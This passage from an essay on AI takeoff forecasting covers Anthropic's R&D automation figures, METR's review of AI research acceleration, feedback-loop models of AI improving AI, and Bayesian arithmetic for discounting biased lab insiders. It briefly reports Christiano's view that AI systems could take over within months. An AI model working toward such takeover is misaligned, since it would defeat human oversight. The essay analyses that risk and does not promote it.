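They also pointed out that developers may not know what their model can do until someone gives it the right input. Players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game that used GPT-3, found they could get it to discuss any topic. A few hundred employees with early access to a model may therefore miss abilities that a million users later discover.

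Later in 2022, Jason Wei and other researchers, many of them at Google, collected dozens of such jumps and called them emergent abilities. The following year, Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford argued that most of the jumps came from how researchers had scored the tests. Three-digit addition shows how steady improvement can produce a jump in scores. Suppose a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and gets credit only if all three are right. Its score is then *p*³. If *p* rises from 20% to 43% and then to 93%, the score goes from 0.8% to 8% and then to 80%, close to the figures for GPT-3.

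Schaeffer's explanation makes the jump less mysterious, but the objection in DeepMind's safety paper still applies. A bookkeeper can't use a sum with one wrong digit, so the model became useful to her quite suddenly.

OpenAI tried to predict abilities as well as loss. It used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power to forecast how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, and it recorded the forecasts before training ended. It predicted the average logarithm of the success rate, which tends to change more smoothly than the rate itself. In the addition example, the logarithm of *p*³ is three times the logarithm of *p*. OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty, and its forecasts were good for all but the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than expected.

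But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. When a small model almost never solves a problem, researchers can't estimate the model's success rate well enough to extrapolate from it. A sudden new ability would also be most noticeable on these hardest problems. OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict, and gave the example of a task on which larger models had done worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

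Even if AI's abilities rose smoothly, their effect on the world might not. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help a lab design better algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. AI could improve much faster at the narrow ones, because a computer can often check whether an algorithm works. AI research might then accelerate for some time while the economy grew at its usual rate, much as the economy does in Yudkowsky's main scenario until the end.

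The scaling laws gave insiders good evidence for one part of gradualism, the claim that general capability rises smoothly as developers put in more resources. They did not show how quickly those resources would grow once AI began doing the research, and that growth rate largely determines how long takeoff lasts.

### Anthropic's figures on automated research

By 2026, researchers were trying to measure how much AI was already speeding up AI research, and the best data were again inside the companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that public benchmarks can't show this effect, so measuring it requires direct evidence from AI companies. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology complained in *When AI Builds AI* that outsiders depend almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

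In September, Anthropic released its R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale developed by Epoch AI. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the scale runs from level 0, where people work without AI, to level 5, where AI works without people. At level 3, AI does large pieces of work under close direction. At level 4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research in February and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work had reached level 3 or higher, but none had reached level 5.

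The Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) describes how Anthropic arrived at these figures. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including staff messages, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then investigated how people carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. The rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months is probably too large to be a rating error, but the exact share deserves less trust because Anthropic used its own product to judge how useful that product was.

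The share also doesn't show how much faster research has become. Suppose people do a project's tasks one after another. If AI finishes 26% of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, the project goes only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real gain could be larger, since AI also helps with most of the other tasks, or smaller, since people have to check its work.

Anthropic measured the pace of progress separately, with its own version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In the spring, the company found that Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the trend of its earlier models. The trend was rising by about 13.6 points a year, so Mythos was about five months ahead. The next model, Opus 4.7, was only about one point above the trend, so Anthropic did not yet have evidence of a sustained doubling in pace. However, Opus 4.7 was weaker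 than Mythos, so its score couldn't show how fast the company's best models were improving.

By the autumn, Anthropic's estimates were higher. In its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, the company estimated that the pace was at least 1.5 times the earlier rate for Opus 5.5 and 1.7 times for Haiku 5.5.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

An outside group then examined much of the same evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes a review that ran from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic showed METR measurements from its training runs, the computing power used in each area of training, the scores of unreleased models and its forecasts for future ones. METR also held about fifteen staff interviews. METR says it took no payment, though it used free access to Anthropic's models for its analysis.

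METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks. On Anthropic's index, the rate had increased 1.9-fold (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that training compute had not grown fast enough to explain this. It guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

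These figures depend a good deal on how METR analysed the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. The company may also tune its models less to the tests than its rivals do. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists other doubts that METR raised, including that progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period.

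METR gave much less weight to what Anthropic's employees said about their own productivity. In informal polls, users of the newest internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR (2026) had earlier surveyed technical workers, who thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates in that survey, which was one reason METR suspected the others were too high.

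Using the newest model every day gives a researcher a strong impression of progress, but not necessarily an accurate one. In a METR experiment in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. A later experiment suggested that AI had begun to save time, but METR (2026) found the result hard to interpret because the people and tasks that benefited most tended to drop out of the study. It also warned that programmers' own estimates of the time they save can be quite unreliable.

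The measurements are better evidence than the impressions, but readers can check only some of them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, and the second is also a safety argument for keeping a trade secret.

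Access to internal evidence did not settle the question for researchers. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. They saw nothing that would clearly stop further progress in the next twelve months, but METR's understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the review.

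METR's work also allows a rough test of bias, because people with different employers judged much the same evidence. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The company had relied on a small staff survey with poorly framed questions, and had overlooked the possibility that research would speed up a great deal before AI could do all of it. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

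In both reviews, Anthropic's reading was more reassuring, as would be expected if a conflict of interest had influenced it. But the measured pace differed only slightly. Anthropic had reported 1.7 and METR found 1.9, mainly because METR included newer models. They disagreed more about whether the evidence justified a warning.

### How strong is the feedback loop?

OpenAI's data gave a less dramatic picture, and in September the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam used them to argue against an imminent intelligence explosion. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, from the economics newsletter Noahpinion, says one of his main points was that OpenAI's models could still automate only short stretches of research. Naam estimated in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that the loop by which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He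 admitted that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same.

Naam returned to the subject in November with newer data from OpenAI and Google. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he looked at the longest research tasks that OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time. Between June and October, the length of these tasks grew much more slowly than either the *AI 2027* scenario or METR's chart of task lengths implied. He thought tests favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, whereas real research is messy.

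Naam used hardly any data from Anthropic, because the company had not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. METR's review covered only Anthropic. The best evidence for slow automation came from OpenAI and the best evidence for fast automation came from Anthropic, and each company had decided what to disclose. Outsiders can't yet tell whether Anthropic is automating its research faster than OpenAI or whether the apparent difference comes from how automation was measured.

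Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out from published data whether the loop could sustain itself. Tom Cunningham, the lead author, is the economist who left OpenAI in 2025, and he now works at METR. Their condition extends the one in DeepMind's model, where progress accelerates if the return to research, *λ*/*β*, exceeds 1. They multiply that return by two further factors, so the loop sustains itself if

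(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1.

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another.

They calculated that the product would exceed 1 if each additional point on Epoch AI's index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimated that the actual gain since the launch of coding agents was about 9% per point, or roughly 60% of the strength the loop needed. They stressed that the data were poor and that the loop appeared to be getting stronger.

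A loop of that strength can still matter a great deal. An improvement of one unit leads to another of 0.6, then 0.36, and so on:

1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5.

If the loop stayed at that strength, algorithms would eventually improve about two and a half times as fast as they would without it. Progress would still slow down if the supply of researchers and chips stopped growing. METR's finding that the pace of progress has doubled is therefore compatible with a loop that can't sustain itself. The finding is harder to reconcile with Naam's estimate that the loop has a tenth to a fifth of the strength it needs to sustain itself. A loop that weak would make progress only 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast, assuming that he and Cunningham's group mean the same thing by strength.

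An acceleration can also be temporary. Suppose training depends on two processes that each use half of the computing power. If AI improves one until it needs almost no computing power but can't improve the other, training becomes only about twice as efficient, and progress stalls. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. A few months of rapid improvement could be the beginning of an explosion or only a spurt, and the lab's staff might not be able to tell which.

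Outsiders' estimates of the quantities in the model vary widely. For example, better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of three to ten each year, depending on the study and what it counts. Nobody outside the labs has figures for how much computing power they spend on running AI systems to do research. Cunningham and colleagues asked companies to publish those figures, their spending on staff and experiments, and the share of technical advances that came from AI. A company could release several of these figures without revealing how its models work.

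In September, Amodei promised employee-level access to outside evaluators, which would also close part of the gap. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the evaluators will come from several organisations, and McCandlish described the plan as separate from METR's review. They would know much of what the staff know without owning shares in the company. But if the company can redact their reports as it did METR's, the public will still have to trust the evaluators about what they saw.

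### Insiders' and outsiders' forecasts

No one seems to have run a proper forecasting contest between lab staff and outsiders, but a few predictions allow a rough comparison. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI systems to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* explained why an outside researcher was sceptical. That period is nearly over, and Anthropic's forecast looks too early. In August 2026, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude was not doing any part of the company's AI research without people.

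Outsiders expected AI progress to speed up less in 2026 than METR later estimated. According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected progress to be 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast as before. METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. The estimates in Anthropic's system cards were closer to METR's eventual figure, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because Anthropic was measuring models it had already trained while Greenblatt was predicting. METR also said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3.

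Mowshowitz thought people should have been less surprised, since the labs had been warning for months that their internal results pointed to faster progress. But he also explained that an outsider who looked only at released models could have seen a single jump, at Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. The acceleration became clear only when unreleased models were included. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic had completed three unreleased models between July and October. Its staff therefore had a lead of up to about four months over outsiders, which is a long time if progress is doubling in speed.

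Outsiders judged some points well from public data. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. That spring, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* concluded that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration. Todd's conclusion is close to METR's later view that other causes had mattered more at first.

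People also disagree about how well *AI 2027*, whose lead author, Kokotajlo, once worked at OpenAI, has held up as a forecast. Mowshowitz reads METR's report as showing progress several months ahead of the scenario. Naam thinks the scenario greatly overestimates what models can do in real research. The forecast looks accurate on Anthropic's index but inaccurate on OpenAI's research tasks.

Nothing in this record suggests that access to the labs' research made people expect a slow takeoff. Anthropic's public forecast was, if anything, too fast. The labs' early results encouraged staff to believe that progress would continue, but that belief is consistent with either a fast or a slow takeoff. Aschenbrenner saw OpenAI's research from the inside and forecast a rapid takeoff in *Situational Awareness*. Christiano argued for continuity before OpenAI existed, so he became a gradualist without seeing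 its training curves. Better evidence from inside the labs therefore explains the spread of gradualism about as poorly as the salaries do.

The newest internal evidence has led Christiano, the best-known gradualist, towards a faster forecast. In November 2026, after METR published its report, he gave three days of talks on the state of AI. According to Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better. World output has not come close to doubling in four years, so if AI did transform the world that quickly, the takeoff would count as fast by the definition Christiano proposed in 2018.

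## How much to discount an interested insider's word

Even if pay doesn't explain why gradualism spread among safety researchers, a particular lab employee's job may still have affected their judgement. When that employee calls takeoff gradual, listeners have to decide how far to believe someone who knows a lot and also has something to gain.

### When the cause of a belief is a reason to doubt it

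Every belief has causes, and many are harmless. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of his belief that a friend's baby is a boy. He holds it because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen, and that memory also supports the belief. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, defines an irrelevant influence as something that has affected a belief but has no bearing on whether it is true. A salary from OpenAI is an irrelevant influence on a belief about takeoff, but the results of OpenAI's training runs are relevant to it.

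The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed such an influence on himself. He chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study in 1961, and later realised that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a sharp distinction between statements true by definition and statements true because of how the world is. Harvard graduates tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction, and was disturbed to think that he did so because he had gone to Oxford.

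White argued that learning that an irrelevant factor influenced your belief is worrying only because it reveals disagreement among able people. Vavova replies that the worry would remain even if nobody disagreed, for instance because a dictator had brainwashed everyone. By the same reasoning, a consensus on takeoff among AI researchers would not be reassuring if nearly all of them worked at the labs and the labs distorted their judgement.

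Her own test is whether people have good reason to think they are mistaken, setting aside the belief in question and the arguments for it. She imagines an experiment in which a woman watches a short video, reads some data on pet therapy and becomes convinced that it works. The experimenters then tell her that half the participants saw a video with hidden cues that made them misread the data, but won't say which half. The woman can't reason that pet therapy works, that she believes it works, and that she was therefore in the half that wasn't misled, because she would be using the belief as evidence for itself. There is a 50% chance that she was misled, so she should be less confident.

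White had warned that requiring people to prove they are reliable before they believe anything would lead to general scepticism, and Vavova does not require it. So a lab researcher can hold opinions about takeoff without first proving that the job has had no effect on them, and a critic must give a reason to suspect that it has. The experiments on conflicts of interest supply a reason, though not a figure like 50%. How much the researcher should then revise depends on the strength and direction of the influence. Vavova accepts that people who don't know the direction may be unable to correct for the influence. Lab researchers may be in that position, since their employers gain from some gradual forecasts and some rapid ones.

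### Why a biased witness can still be right

*Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (Ballantyne 2015) discusses a man at a school music contest who thinks Aksel played better than Kirsten and turns out to be Aksel's father. The person in the next seat can discount his opinion without first deciding who played better. But his bias doesn't show that Aksel played worse, since the fathers of the best performers are usually biased too.

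Critics go wrong if they start from the premise that takeoff will be fast and conclude that the lab researchers must be biased because they are clever, have seen the evidence, and still say it will be gradual. Ballantyne calls this dogmatic dismissal and points out that it would let anyone dismiss any opponent. Gradualists could use it just as easily against MIRI.

He makes an exception for questions on which the evidence is overwhelming. If clever people have seen photographs of the earth from space and still say it is flat, something has gone wrong with their judgement. He takes the same view of scientists who accept oil money and deny human-caused climate change. This weakens the comparison between AI companies and oil companies that several of OpenAI's critics have made. The evidence on climate change shows that the oil industry's scientists were wrong, so people can go on to ask why.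 Nobody has evidence of that quality about takeoff, so critics have to support the charge of bias without it.

A critic should also look for anything that might offset the bias. For example, Aksel's father might be a professional contest judge trained to avoid favouritism. Ballantyne thinks people rarely search for such "enlightening" factors in those who disagree with them. Many safety researchers at labs entered the field because they feared AI, and that fear could offset the influence of their employer's interest in reassuring the public.

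### One insider's word

A simple calculation with illustrative, unmeasured inputs shows how large the discount could be. Suppose a listener starts with a probability of 0.5 that takeoff will be gradual, and an unbiased insider would say "gradual" with probability 0.8 if that is true and 0.2 if it isn't. Because the listener starts at 0.5, Bayes' theorem gives their updated probability as the chance of hearing "gradual" if it is true, divided by the sum of that chance and the chance of hearing it if it is false.

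0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8

Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the insider would say "gradual" regardless of the truth. The insider then says "gradual" with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if takeoff will be gradual, and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it won't.

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6

The insider's word now raises the probability by 0.1 instead of 0.3. The word of an outsider with no stake who was right only 60% of the time would raise it just as much. Better information does little to make up for the bias. Even if the insider were always right when unbiased, hearing "gradual" would raise the probability only to 1 / (1 + 0.5), or about 0.67.

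But however likely the bias is, hearing this insider say "gradual" never lowers the probability of gradual takeoff below its starting value of 0.5. If the chance of bias is 90%, the probability is about 0.52. Bias among lab researchers can at most cancel the evidence from what they say, so it isn't a reason to conclude that takeoff will be fast.

The same insider's word is much stronger evidence if they say "fast". This is testimony against interest, a statement that harms the speaker or their employer if people believe it. In this example, a biased insider would never say "fast", so the listener hears it with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 if takeoff will be gradual and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 if it won't.

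0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2

If an insider who may be biased towards gradual takeoff says "fast", the probability of gradual takeoff falls to 0.2, just as it would if the insider were known to be unbiased, so the testimony needs no discount. This assumes that a biased insider never says "fast", but the result changes little without that assumption. If a biased insider said "fast" one time in twenty, the probability would fall to about 0.23.

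The calculation's crudest assumption is that bias is all or nothing. In the experiments with buyers' and sellers' advisers, taking a side shifted people's valuations but didn't completely determine them. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, by an alignment researcher who used to study bias in intelligence analysis, traces confirmation bias to several causes, some of them partly rational, such as differences in what people already believed. A gradualist at a lab may give too much weight to a smooth curve and still change their mind after a large jump. Their word is better evidence than that of someone who would say "gradual" whatever happened.

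### Ten insiders who agree

Critics and defenders of the labs both cite how many researchers hold a view, but how much evidence that number provides depends on whether the researchers share a bias. Suppose ten insiders all say "gradual", and each has an independent, even chance of being biased. If each has a 0.9 chance of saying "gradual" when takeoff will be gradual and a 0.6 chance when it won't, each answer multiplies the odds of a gradual takeoff by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. Ten such answers raise even odds to 1.5¹⁰, or about 57.7 to 1.

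57.7 / (57.7 + 1) ≈ 0.98

Suppose instead that one common cause, such as the company's culture, has biased either all ten or none of them, with an even chance of each. The probability that all ten say "gradual" is then:

- 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.554 if takeoff will be gradual
- 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.500 if it won't

0.554 / (0.554 + 0.500) ≈ 0.53

Ten insiders who all predict gradual takeoff are now less persuasive than one, whose word raised the probability of gradual takeoff to 60%. Even if takeoff will be gradual, ten unbiased people who are each right 80% of the time would all say so only about 11% of the time. The insiders' agreement therefore raises the probability that they share a bias from 50% to about 95%.

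A single dissenter would reverse this. If nine said "gradual" and one said "fast", the listener would know that they had no shared bias, and the probability of a gradual takeoff would rise above 0.999. Real groups are less clear-cut, and even unbiased researchers can make the same mistake if they have all read the same papers. But a majority view is still more credible when some colleagues openly reject it, so a company that stops dissenters from publishing makes its other employees less credible. Lab employees do disagree about takeoff, as the interviews by Field and his co-authors showed.

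Hiring can also produce agreement without biasing anyone. Ballantyne mentions a juror who knows that a lawyer will call only experts who support the lawyer's side. The juror may discount their testimony even if every expert is impartial. Suppose 100 researchers form their views outside the labs, and that 80 of them become gradualists if takeoff will be gradual but only 20 if it won't. A lab that wants ten gradualists can find them in either case. Their agreement leaves the listener's probability of gradual takeoff at 0.5, although they reached their view honestly before the lab hired them. The number of gradualists among all 100 researchers would be far more informative.

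### When the employer also gains from rapid forecasts

The example so far assumes that bias pushes only towards "gradual", but AI companies also benefit when people expect rapid progress. Suppose the insider still has an even chance of being biased, but a biased insider is now equally likely to say "gradual" or "fast" regardless of the truth. The listener hears "gradual" with probability 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65 if takeoff will be gradual and 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35 if it won't, so hearing it raises the probability of gradual takeoff to 0.65. By the same arithmetic, hearing "fast" lowers that probability to 0.35.

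| The insider | Probability of gradual takeoff after "gradual" | After "fast" |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Even chance of bias towards "gradual" | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Even chance of bias, equally likely in either direction | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Even chance of bias towards "fast" | 0.80 | 0.40 |

An insider whose bias could favour either answer is slightly more believable when saying "gradual", and much less believable when saying "fast", than one whose bias could only favour "gradual". Forecasting rapid progress is therefore not enough to make the warnings that Pachocki and Amodei gave in September 2026 testimony against interest. That depends on what each speaker's company would lose if people acted on the statement.

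An employee who says their lab's next training run is too dangerous is speaking against their own interest, whether takeoff is fast or slow.

### Which witnesses help most

Data that others can check is better evidence than the word of any witness in these examples, because readers can judge it without trusting whoever published it. Naam's argument from OpenAI's figures, for example, doesn't depend on what OpenAI's staff believed. Companies can still choose which data to publish, as the lawyer chooses her experts, but they have less room to do so if they announce a forecast before they know the result. OpenAI recorded its predictions for GPT-4 internally before training ended, which helps, but they would have been even more convincing if it had published them then.

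Outsiders with access to a lab, such as METR's reviewers at Anthropic, have less reason than the staff to reassure the public. But a company that decides whom to admit and what to redact can still shape what the public learns, even if the reviewers are honest.

A lab can't have caused an opinion that someone published before working there, so a listener doesn't need to discount what Christiano wrote in 2014 or what Shah said in 2019 because of a salary. But those early statements can't reflect anything either researcher later learned inside a lab, and someone who repeats the view after joining isn't a second independent source. Searching a lab's staff for early gradualists also brings back the problem of selection, which a listener can avoid by looking at everyone who wrote about takeoff in 2014.

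Former staff have some inside knowledge and more freedom to speak than current staff. They are much better witnesses if they have also given up their shares and no agreement limits what they can say. Their knowledge goes out of date quickly, though. Someone who left OpenAI in 2024 can describe how the company reasoned and how its earlier models improved, but has little firsthand knowledge of the models on which 2026 forecasts are based.

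### The interests of critics and former staff

Defenders of the labs can object that former staff and outside critics have interests too, such as Aschenbrenner's investment firm or a non-profit's need for donors. Ignoring everyone with an interest would rule out almost everyone who knows the subject.

The same arithmetic applies to the critics. If there is an even chance that a critic would say "fast" regardless, hearing "fast" lowers the probability of a gradual takeoff from 0.5 to 0.4. If a lab employee with the opposite bias then says "gradual", the two statements cancel and the probability returns to 0.5. But if the critic says "gradual", the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8, because the critic is speaking against their own interest. A MIRI researcher who became a gradualist would be a valuable witness for that reason. So is Christiano, now that he expects very rapid progress, since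 his reputation rests partly on his case for a slow takeoff.

The discounts need not be equal. Shares worth millions of dollars may distort a person's judgement more or less than a reputation does, and the experiments on advisers' pay were too small to settle which kind of interest matters most. A listener also has to judge how likely each side is to be biased, and people are bad at this. Ballantyne reviews experiments in which people readily saw bias in others but missed it in themselves. They judged others by their behaviour and themselves by introspection, which can't detect most biases. In one study, American and Canadian students who disagreed with the US president's decision to invade Iraq thought him more self-interested than students who agreed with it did. Other experiments found that people sometimes overestimate how biased others are.

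Someone who already expects a fast takeoff will therefore probably overestimate the chance that a lab's gradualists are biased, and a gradualist will probably overestimate the chance that MIRI's researchers are. If the chance of bias in the first example were really one in four instead of one in two, the insider's word would raise the probability to 0.68 instead of 0.6.

Rechecking one's own reasoning is a poor remedy for bias. Ballantyne compares it to a pilot at high altitude who suspects that a lack of oxygen has impaired her thinking. Her fuel calculations will look right to her whether or not they are, so she needs an oxygen detector. Psychologists recommend arguing against one's first judgement, but they have found that people who try hard to do so sometimes become more convinced that they were right. People can also use what they know about bias to attack other people's arguments.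 In *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*, Yudkowsky recalls that when he told his mother about such research and hastily added that she should apply the same scepticism to herself, she said it was great and that she was going to use it all the time.

Ballantyne wants something similar to the rules for journal editors, who step aside when they have a personal interest in a decision, though he is unsure how this would work for beliefs. One modest version is to decide how much to discount an insider's word, based on their job, shares and past statements, before learning what they think about takeoff.
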